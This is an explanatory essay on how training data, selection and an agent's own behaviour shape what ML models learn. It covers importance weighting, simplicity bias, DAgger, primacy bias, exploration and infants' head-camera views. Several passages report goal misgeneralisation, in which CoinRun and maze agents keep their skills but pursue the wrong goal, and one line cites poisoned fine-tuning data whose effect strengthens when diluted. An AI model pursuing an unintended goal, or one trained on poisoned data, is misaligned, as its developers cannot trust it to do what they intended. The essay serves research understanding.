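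Learning from correlations can leave errors that an ordinary test hardly reveals. In a sorting task, the transformers sometimes spliced numbers together, such as returning 6582 and 6689 when the inputs were 6589 and 6682. This happened in 6.6% of test cases where the hundreds digits and the units digits implied opposite orders, and in 3.6% where they agreed. The overall error rate on ordinary test cases was 1.7%. Addition models with up to 100 million weights learned the digits in the same order, as did a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion, so size alone didn't change this order.

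### Correcting a biased sample

Leaving out some training texts improved Zhang and colleagues' language models. But a selected sample no longer represents the population it came from, so a learner that fits it may learn a rule that is wrong for the population.

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Someone builds a balanced training set of 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. In this set, 90 of the 100 positive tests belong to sick patients, so a classifier will learn that a positive test means a 90% chance of disease, although the chance among all patients who test positive is 8.3%.

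*Importance weights* correct the difference. As Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, explain, the program multiplies the loss on each example x by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q is how common such examples are in the population of interest and p is how common they are in the sample. Averages over the weighted sample then equal, on average, those over the population.

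| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 1% | 99% |
| Share of the sample | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Positive tests in the sample | 90 | 10 |
| Positive tests after weighting | 1.8 | 19.8 |

The weighted chance of disease after a positive test is 1.8 / 21.6, or 8.3%, which is the correct value. But the weighting reduces precision. Nearly all the weight falls on the healthy half, so the 200 weighted examples estimate an average only about as precisely as 102 equally weighted ones would.

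The original population isn't always the right target. If missing a sick patient is much worse than a false alarm, a developer may want the rare class to count for more than 1%. Weighting also can't replace missing cases. If the sample has no sick patients, p is zero for them and there are no examples to weight.

### When a network can fit everything

Weights matter most when a model can't avoid making some mistakes, because they determine which mistakes are penalised most. A large network can often fit every training example, which leaves no mistakes to trade off. Byrd and Lipton trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different weights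 agreed on 82% of test pictures, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random seed.

The usual loss function explains why the effect fades. For an example that the network already classifies correctly, the loss is about e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the right answer wins. A weight of w turns this into

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. When a network can separate the classes perfectly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing its margins without limit, and a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. The boundary between the classes ends up depending on where the closest examples lie, however heavily each one counts. Earlier researchers had proved this for linear networks, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave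 a formal account for deep ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and also found that the effect faded.

Importance weights keep some of their effect if something stops the margins from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large network parameters did this, though the strength of the correction then depended on the strength of the penalty. Stopping training early also works. In their test on BERT, a language model that developers typically fine-tune for three or four epochs, the effect of the more extreme importance weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. A language model in single-pass pretraining never fits its data perfectly, so by the same reasoning importance weights should continue to matter there. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that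 computing the weights from a network's learned representation, instead of from the raw inputs, gave the highest average accuracy of four variants over six datasets.

Removing examples has a different effect from giving them less weight. When Byrd and Lipton deleted some of the cats or dogs, the network labelled more pictures as the animal that remained common, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found the same contrast in networks much larger than they needed to be. Removing part of the majority reduced errors on minority groups, but giving those groups more weight did not.

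Their explanation is that networks tend to learn solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In the cow-and-camel collection, a network can use background colour for the 900 ordinary photographs and memorise the 100 unusual ones. Showing the unusual ones 50 times each only helps it to memorise them. Keeping all 100 unusual photographs and just 100 ordinary ones instead means background colour predicts the animal only half the time, so using it no longer helps. But this discards 800 photographs, and a network trained on only 200 may learn animal shapes badly.

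*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate when a network will give up a shortcut. It treats learning as compression, where the preferred rule minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels it leaves uncertain. Suppose the shape rule takes 500 more bits to describe than the colour rule. If the colour rule is wrong for 10% of photographs, correcting it takes about 0.47 bits per photograph, so the shape rule gives a shorter total description after roughly 1,070 photographs. If the colour rule is wrong for 1%, correcting it takes 0.08 bits per photograph and the switch comes after about 6,200. If it is never wrong, the switch never comes. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. However, nobody can measure the description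 length of a rule inside a large model, so the theory is better at explaining why a switch happens than at predicting when.

### Two rules and no deciding case

When the selected data fit two rules equally well, as they did for shape and colour once the unusual photographs were removed, which rule is learned depends on the learner. Neural networks usually learn the simpler one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks were trained on artificial data in which one simple feature and several complex ones all helped predict the label. The networks relied on the simple feature alone. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, even though the complex features were intact.

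The best-known example in reinforcement learning is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward, but because the coin is always at the far right, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns "get the coin" or "run to the end".

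Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. This is a different and often more dangerous problem than an agent failing to cope with the new levels.

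The raw score can make the failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a program that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding obstacles.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time. The training levels were consistent with either choice, since colour and shape had always identified the same object.

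### How few moved coins are enough?

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents' behaviour, and larger shares improved it further. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares between 0% and 2%, so a smaller share might be enough. Small changes to every level can also work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

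These figures don't carry over to other games. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in one corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an easier substitute led to different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents needed such levels to make up about 10% of the total in two of the three games, and about 1% in the third, to learn the intended goal.

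A small share of deciding levels may not be enough to teach the right goal. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training rarely finds the very best policy, and a process that stops within 0.01 points of it could stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, when the share of deciding levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as good enough.

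Contrasting examples don't always weaken an unwanted rule. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data.

### Choosing levels by regret

A developer who knew which levels separated the two goals could simply add more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find them without knowing what the wrong goal is. For each level θ, they calculate the *regret* of the current policy π:

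G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, but its regret is close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. A training program that favours levels with high regret will therefore pick out the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere and repeat them until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Importance weights would do the opposite, by returning those levels to their original 1% share. Even with well-chosen levels, the agent's own movements determine what it experiences within each one.

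In theory, a policy whose worst regret on any level is close to the minimum can't misgeneralise badly on any mix of those levels. The researchers tested two practical methods. One keeps a store of levels on which the agent has had high regret and trains on those. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, both methods produced agents that looked for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had it elsewhere. When regret was calculated exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

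Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score for each level, which the researchers got from a program that solved the mazes. Without such a program, the methods used the highest score the agent had reached on the level as an estimate. This worked less well, especially in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. In that game's deciding levels, chests were scarce and the agent seldom reached a high score by chance, so the estimate was too low and the regret went undetected. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

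The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels and that the training program can produce such levels. When the original levels contained no deciding cases, choosing among them by regret could not help. In that situation, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation only if its edits could create deciding cases, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

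## How does an agent's behaviour change what it learns?

A mouse that learns to find cheese by running through a maze trains only on the corridors it enters. Its policy determines which corridors those are, and each update to the policy can send it somewhere else. Researchers describe this with the *visitation distribution*, which is how often each situation, or *state*, occurs when an agent follows a given policy. For a task of T steps, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as

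d_π(s) = (1/T) · Σ P(s_t = s)

where P(s_t = s) is the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s at step t, and the sum runs over all T steps. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, use a version that sums over an unlimited number of steps, (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), where a number γ below 1 makes later steps count for less.

Suppose each attempt at a maze lasts ten steps. The agent spends one step at a junction and the other nine in either the left or right room. If it goes left half the time, each room supplies 45% of its data. If an update raises the probability of going left to 99%, the right room's share falls to 0.9%, one-fiftieth of what it was, even though the maze hasn't changed.

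An agent's training runs in a loop. Each update to the weights creates a new policy, and the states that policy visits determine the next data. In supervised learning, an update changes only the network's answers. An agent's loss is averaged over d_π, the distribution of states that its policy π visits, so an update changes both the agent's answers and the states it is scored on. Ross and colleagues point out that this can make the overall problem non-convex even if the loss in every state is convex.

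### Giving up on the better option

Even a simple agent can get stuck in this loop. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. It knows that option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.6 on average, but the agent doesn't know this. The agent starts with B and switches to A for good if its average payoff from B falls below 0.5.

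Two thirds of such agents give up the better option. To see why, count each payoff from B as a step up and each zero as a step down. The average falls below 0.5 when the agent first gets one step below where it started. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 it happens on the first try. Otherwise the agent is one step up and has to fall by one step twice, which has probability x². So

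x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. B gives a reward more often than not, so some agents never fall below where they started. The correct solution is therefore 2/3, or 0.4/0.6.

Most of these agents stop trying B early, and 40% stop after a single try, estimating its value at zero when it is actually 0.6. If a learner instead received 100 trials of B whatever its estimate, there would be only about a 2% chance of its average falling below 0.5, and that chance would shrink towards zero with more trials.

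An agent that overestimates B keeps choosing it, and the payoffs bring the estimate down, but one that underestimates B stops choosing it and so gets no further evidence to correct the error.

The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes trying actions that don't currently look best. If the agent picks an option at random in 10% of steps, it keeps collecting evidence about B and will eventually return to it. Once the agent prefers B, half of its random picks still go to A and lose 0.1 each, so the average loss is only 0.005 per step.

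### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar places

An agent can also learn by copying an expert, without any rewards. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action in every state the expert visited. This is ordinary supervised learning, but when the network acts, its own actions determine which state comes next.

Suppose the network picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each step of the task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and colleagues show that over T steps the network's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The excess would be at most Tε if each mistake affected only the step where it happened. The extra factor of T appears because a mistake can take the network to states the expert never visited, which its training didn't cover, and it may then keep making mistakes until the end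 of the task.

If a learner never recovers from its first driving mistake, the probability that it is lost at step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, where ε is its error rate per step before that mistake. With an error rate of 0.1%, it spends an average of 4.9 steps lost on a 100-step drive and 18.8 on a 200-step drive, so doubling the length almost quadruples the time it spends lost. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

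More demonstrations may not help much. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so even a thousand laps contain few examples of how to get back from the edge.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), which first trains the learner on the expert's demonstrations. DAgger then lets the learner act, records the states it reaches and asks the expert for the right action in each. It adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behaviour cloning with interactive data collection.

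After enough rounds, the best policy found has an extra cost of at most

uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate that a single policy could achieve over all the states the learners visited, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert driver can always get back on course within five steps, u is about 5. For a 200-step drive with a 0.1% error rate, uTε is then 1, compared with 18.8 lost steps for the driver that never recovers.

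The improvement depends on the learner being able to recover from mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is T²ε again. The expert must also be available to judge the states the learner reaches, and the learner must be able to match the expert's answers in all of them.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A simple linear controller steered the kart using a shrunken image of the screen, and a human player provided about 1,000 new training examples per round. With behaviour cloning, further laps by the human did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Both methods used the same amount of data, so DAgger's advantage came from which states the data covered.

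In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles, where the expert had never been. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and the learner learned to get out of them. With the best version of DAgger, Mario travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. This version let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, so it collected less data from places where Mario was stuck.

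The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where a program read words one letter at a time and used its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. Only a small part of the input depended on the program's earlier answers, so its mistakes could do less damage.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a stronger guarantee for behaviour cloning than earlier theory did. It covers learners trained with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a low predicted probability for the expert's action and is standard for language models. Suppose the expert never acts at random, the learner uses the same network at every step, and that network can represent the expert's policy exactly. With n demonstrations of a T-step task and N possible policies, the learner's performance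 then falls short of the expert's by at most about T · log(N)/n, compared with T² · log(N)/n in the older analysis. For a 200-step task, the same guarantee needs 200 times fewer demonstrations.

This is consistent with the T²ε result, which takes the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the chance that a whole run departs from the expert's. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled for task length, the learner fell no further short of the expert on longer tasks. They also prove that, without further assumptions, querying the expert during training can't improve on this guarantee.

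Behaviour cloning may have failed on the kart because the linear controller probably could not represent the human's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues themselves expect that asking the expert often helps in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain when it does.

### Learning from another agent's experience

An agent's own choices can restrict its data, so one alternative is to learn from the experience of a more successful agent. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested this with pairs of agents on Atari video games. An active agent played and learned as usual, while a passive agent never played during training and learned only from the active agent's experience. Both had the same architecture and trained on the same batches in the same order. The only other difference between them was their random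 starting weights. The design follows a 1963 experiment on vision in young animals.

Across 57 games, the passive agents generally did much worse than the active ones, a gap that Ostrovski and colleagues call the *tandem effect*. After 100 million steps of play, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited. The order, frequency and selection of the training examples can't explain this, because they were identical for both.

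This happens because of how the agents choose actions. Their networks estimate the *value* of each action, meaning the total reward likely to follow it, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose jumping is worth 10 and ducking is worth 8, but both agents' networks put ducking at 11. The active agent ducks, receives less reward than estimated and lowers the estimate. The passive agent can't correct its own estimate until the active agent ducks, which becomes rare once the active agent has learned to jump. If an agent has ten actions and acts at random in 1% of steps, each action it doesn't prefer makes up only about 0.1% of the data for that state.

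The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It learns from the active agent's estimates of future reward instead of its own | Small improvement |
| The active agent acts at random more often | Comes closer to the active agent's score |
| The game sometimes ignores an action and repeats the previous one | No substantial change |
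| It makes more updates on the same data | Does worse |
| 10–20% of its data comes from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| Half of its data comes from its own play | No gap |

The passive agent improved when the data covered more of the actions it might choose. Randomness in the game itself did not help, because it doesn't add to the data any actions that the active agent would otherwise avoid.

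In a stricter version of the test, the researchers trained one agent and then made an identical copy. One of the two stopped learning and kept playing, while the other learned from that play without acting, so its data came from the same policy it started with. In all but the easiest games, the learner's performance quickly collapsed. It also collapsed when the learner only had to predict the rewards that had followed each action, which is ordinary supervised learning. The learner predicted well for the usual actions but badly for unusual ones, and overestimating a few of these was enough to ruin its play.

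Passive learning can still work. Ostrovski and colleagues note that earlier researchers had successfully trained agents on all of another agent's roughly 200 million training steps, while their own passive agents used only the latest million. When they trained the passive network to match the active network's value estimates directly, the performance gap shrank greatly and closed in some games. They suspect that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed body of data, but they tested only agents that choose actions by estimated value. DAgger's learners also did better with data from states they had reached themselves, although an expert supplied the right answers.

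### Early experience that sticks

An agent that collects its own data can still fail to learn from it. Many agents store their experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, so they can use each experience several times. Early experience is sampled more often because it has been in the buffer longest. If an agent draws one stored example at random after each of a million steps, it will draw the example from step 1,000 about 6.9 times on average and the one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

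*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes the *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit to early experience in a way that harms later learning. In one experiment, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then trained normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

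Nobody would train an agent like this in practice, so a milder version of the experiment used nine updates per step instead of the usual one. This agent also did badly. But an agent with fresh weights, given the failing agent's stored experience, quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had collected good enough data but could not learn from it. Since the new agent also went on to act for itself, its success is compatible with the tandem effect.

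To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically resetting some or all of the network to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores for three learning methods, each at its best settings. The Atari and robot scores are on different scales.

| Method and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
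| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | 569 | 762 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step, which is when overfitting to early data is most likely. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score. They brought no major benefit on some tasks, such as one in which a robot already ran well. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful, so the benefit came from discarding what the network had learned from the data and training it again on the same data.

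In one task where rewards were rare, an agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but made no progress. With resets, it learned to perform almost perfectly. The useful experience was already in the buffer, so more exploration would not have been the obvious fix.

### Features left over from earlier data

Early data can also make a network generalise worse, even if its training performance recovers completely. As an agent improves, it reaches new states, and its early data stops being typical. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) imitated such changes with CIFAR-10 photographs, so that no agent's behaviour could complicate the comparison.

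The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks for 2,500 epochs. For the first 1,000, they altered the training data and gradually returned it to normal. One network started with a small part of the dataset, which then grew. Another started with wrong labels, which the researchers gradually corrected. A third started with wrong labels that changed at random every epoch. For the last 1,500 epochs, every network trained on the full dataset with correct labels.

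| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels that change every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stay the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small but growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, but those with altered early data made more mistakes on new ones. The growing dataset did the most harm. Wu and colleagues tried similar random curricula on the same photographs, and some did no harm. Those runs lasted only about 100 epochs, so the network had far less time to overfit to its first examples.

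Igl and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call *legacy features*, which a network learned from earlier data and tends to reuse when the data changes if they are fairly useful, even if better ones exist. To test this, they trained networks on altered data and then on normal data, and measured how useful the first set of features was for the normal task. Features that gave about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, apparently because the network replaced them, while those that gave about 60% did much more. This result also makes it unlikely that the early training had simply reduced the network's ability to learn, since the least useful features would then have done the most harm.

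Training a fresh network to copy the old one's answers can avoid the problem. When Igl and colleagues trained new networks on the damaged networks' predictions for the training photographs, test accuracy returned to normal. They then applied this method to agents, periodically training a new network to imitate the current agent and then replace it. In a climbing game, this improved scores on unseen levels but not on the training levels, while in another game it improved both. The new networks had a steadier stream of data than the agents they replaced, so the results support the idea that changing data harms generalisation in agents too, though copying into a fresh network can also help when the data has never changed.

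### Exploring more than the task requires

Exploration helps the two-option agent find the better payoff. It can also teach an agent about parts of the world it doesn't yet need to know about. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a very small example to separate these two benefits.

The agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid. In training, it always started in one corner, with the goal four moves away along the edge. It earned 2 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.04 for every other move, so the best possible score was 1.88. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away, where the best possible score was 1.72. The agent kept a separate value for every action in every square, so it could not generalise from one square to another and could learn about a square only by visiting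 it.

The researchers compared two ways of exploring. The *ε-greedy* method takes a random action with a small fixed probability and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. The other method takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln t / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried a in s, and c sets how strongly the agent explores. The added term is a bonus that is large for actions the agent has rarely tried. In the two-option example, suppose the first try of B gives no reward, and the agent adds the bonus only to B because it already knows A's reward. With c = 0.3, the bonus passes 0.5 at step 17 and the agent tries B again.

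Both kinds of agent soon learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agents with the bonus also reliably took the best route, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse on average and varied widely between runs. During training, the ε-greedy agents had seldom gone far from the short route once they found it. Both methods had equally good training scores by the end, so the difference in the test came from what the agents had learned about the rest of the grid.

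Jiang and colleagues compared this with DAgger. In a new level, an agent often ends up in states that a well-trained agent would rarely reach in the old ones, and it copes better if it has been in similar states before. To apply the idea to large networks, they trained several value estimators together and favoured actions on which the estimators disagreed. They separated this disagreement from randomness in the outcomes, which more data can't remove. Their method was the first based on action values to match or beat the best existing results on both Procgen and Crafter, which test generalisation in computer-generated game worlds. These results are weaker evidence than the grid results, because better exploration also speeds up learning in the training levels.

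Exploration can only reveal what the training levels contain. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could not have learned whether it should get the coin or reach the end, even by exploring every corner.

Exploring everything is also impractical in large worlds. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists this as one of the root causes of poor generalisation. Fan and Xiao argue that when experience is limited, agents waste much of it if they visit unfamiliar states regardless of how valuable those states are. Their method keeps adjusting which exploratory behaviours it uses, and performed about as well on Atari games as an earlier agent that needed 500 times as much data. The agents were tested on the games they trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how much exploration is best for new levels.

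### Training without noise

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found that training an agent in a world without noise sometimes prepares it better for a noisy test than training it in a noisy world. The name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the strokes better indoors than outside in the wind.

The experiment used small versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. Random noise was added to the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, so the game occasionally jumped to a state that was normally out of reach. One group of agents trained and was tested in the noisy game, while another trained in the normal game and was tested in the noisy one. Results were averaged over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 games.

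On one PacMan layout, agents trained in the normal game scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in the noisy game itself. This was true at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring. The effect also occurred in others of the 60 game variants studied, including some that changed how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle behaved instead of adding noise, but it did not occur in every variant.

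Bono and colleagues connect the exceptions to exploration. Agents trained in the normal game did worse in the noisy test when they had not tried the same actions in the same states as agents trained in the noisy game. When both groups had explored in much the same way, the agents from the normal game did as well or better. This may be because noise makes each outcome a less reliable guide to an action's value, so an agent in the noisy game learns less from the same amount of experience. If so, training without noise would help only if the agent still visits the states it will have to handle in the test.

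This agrees with the experiments on passive learning, where the data improved when the agent acted randomly but not when the game interfered randomly. But the games were small and most of the agents stored values in a table, so it is unclear how often the effect would appear in large networks or real robots.

### Is this the path dependence that matters for safety?

A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* predicted that safety-relevant path dependence will come mainly from a model's influence on its own training data or feedback. The commenter expected this influence by default in reinforcement learning and in *active learning*, where a system chooses which examples people label. Ordinary language-model pretraining lacks it because the text doesn't depend on what the model predicts.

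An agent's behaviour can change what it learns. In the two-option example, identical agents in an identical world split into two groups because of luck in their first few tries, and more time would not bring the groups back together. A fixed dataset can't produce this split, because the later evidence arrives even after an unlucky start. Reinforcement learning on a language model's own answers creates the same kind of feedback loop between behaviour and training data.

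But the experiments do not show that an agent's behaviour is the main source of path dependence. Some of the strongest path dependence in agents arises inside the network. The robot agent overfitted to its early experience, even though a fresh network could learn well from the data it had collected. The networks trained on altered photographs had no influence over their data, yet their early training had a permanent effect. LeDoux's network had no influence over the order of its sums either.

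Nearly all the experiments on agents also measured how well the agents performed, whereas the safety question is mostly about what they try to do. An agent that plays badly because of its early experience is easy to notice. It would be more worrying if two agents scored equally well but one pursued the wrong goal because of what it happened to try first. The CoinRun agents did pursue the wrong goal, but they did so because of how people had built the levels, and the agents' own choices could not have corrected this.

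The training method also affects how strongly an agent's behaviour shapes what it learns. Exploration, expert corrections and data from other sources all weaken this feedback loop. The loop may still be strong even if separate training runs reach the same result, because every agent might abandon the same option for the same reason, and a few forced tries of that option at the start could have changed the result for all of them.

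The prediction is therefore plausible for systems that learn mainly from their own behaviour, but its claim about which source matters most is untested. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* suggests starting with a task where about half of all runs end with the wrong goal, and checking whether each run's final goal can be predicted from the model halfway through training. Researchers could then swap the early data between runs that ended with different goals. If the final goal followed the data instead of the starting weights, that would directly support the commenter's view.

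## What does having a body do to the stream of experience?

The Atari experiment with active and passive agents follows a study of kittens that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in darkness, except for about three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum in a harness, while the other rode in a basket at the opposite end of a pivoting bar. The bar passed the walker's movements to the basket, so both kittens saw much the same things. After roughly 30 hours of this, the walkers put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided a sheet of glass over a drop. The riders did none of this reliably, although their eyes reacted normally to light. The riders caught up after two days of moving freely in a lit room.

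The riders failed at guiding their movements by sight because the basket had deprived them of the data for learning to do so. Their view changed whatever their own legs did, so they could not learn, as a walking kitten can, how taking a step changes what they see. This is a narrower conclusion than the one many people have since drawn from the result, that animals must act in order to learn to see. Attention may also have contributed to the riders' failure. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that could not walk around still learned to judge depth if they had moving toy cars to watch.

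Developmental psychologists still disagree about how much early learning depends on action. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) criticise a proposal that infants' sensory learning is at first disconnected from their goals and actions. They argue that infants are active from birth, and that learning by acting and learning from statistical regularities interact as children develop.

Two animals in the same room normally get different views because they have different bodies, and the basket removed this effect too. *Embodied sampling* is the way a learner's own body, movement and attention select what it experiences. Researchers study it by fitting children with head cameras, then training networks on the recordings to find out how useful the selected views are.

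### Short arms and large toys

Toddlers hold toys close to their eyes because their arms are short. A toy 10 cm wide spans about 28° of the view at a distance of 20 cm but less than 10° at 60 cm, so at the shorter distance it covers almost nine times as much of the image and hides more of the background. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) reports that when Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, recorded his own children, he found that their views differed so much from his that they could not see the things he was pointing at.

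Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2018), in *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, collected toddlers' views as training data for object recognition. Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning*, asked whether such views are also better for learning names. Thirty-four toddlers, aged 15 to 24 months, each played with a parent in a room with 24 toys, while both wore head cameras and eye trackers. The researchers found 1,459 times when a parent named a toy and took the three seconds of video from the start of each. They labelled the frames with the toy's name and blurred them away from the point of gaze to mimic human vision. They then trained ResNet-50 on either the children's or the parents' frames and tested it on clean photographs of the same toys.

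With 200 naming events, the network reached 16.12% accuracy when trained on the toddlers' views and 8.32% when trained on the parents', compared with about 4% for guessing. Adding more events improved accuracy only for the toddlers' views. Both sets of views came from the same play sessions, with the same toys, names and moments, so the gap came from what each person had in view and in focus. However, the network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it used the toddlers' video to learn which names went with which toys, rather than to learn vision from scratch.

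Tsutsui and colleagues split the children's naming events in several ways and trained a separate network on each part, to find out which properties of the views mattered.

| Property of the naming event | Accuracy if true | Accuracy if false |
|---|---|---|
| The child looked at one object for more than 60% of the time | 30.53% | 23.26% |
| That object was the toy the parent named | 39.27% | 8.42% |
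| The named toy filled more than 6% of the view | 30.50% | 18.81% |

Looking at the named toy made by far the largest difference. When a child looked steadily at another toy, the name was in effect a wrong label for the object in the sharp part of the image. The right 298 events gave better accuracy than all 750 events of steady looking. In 40% of those 750, the child was looking at something other than the named toy.

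Larger toys gave higher accuracy both when the child looked steadily at the named toy (24.27% against 12.18%) and when the child's gaze wandered (17.07% against 12.88%), so size mattered separately from attention. These splits compare children's views only with each other, so they show what makes a view useful but not how much of the gap between children and parents each property explains.

### Many views of one thing

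Someone handling a toy sees it from many sides in quick succession. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (Tsutsui, Crandall and Yu, 2021) found that, in recordings of similar play, children's views of each toy were larger and also more varied than their parents'. Both saw a toy car from its usual angles, but only the children saw its underside.

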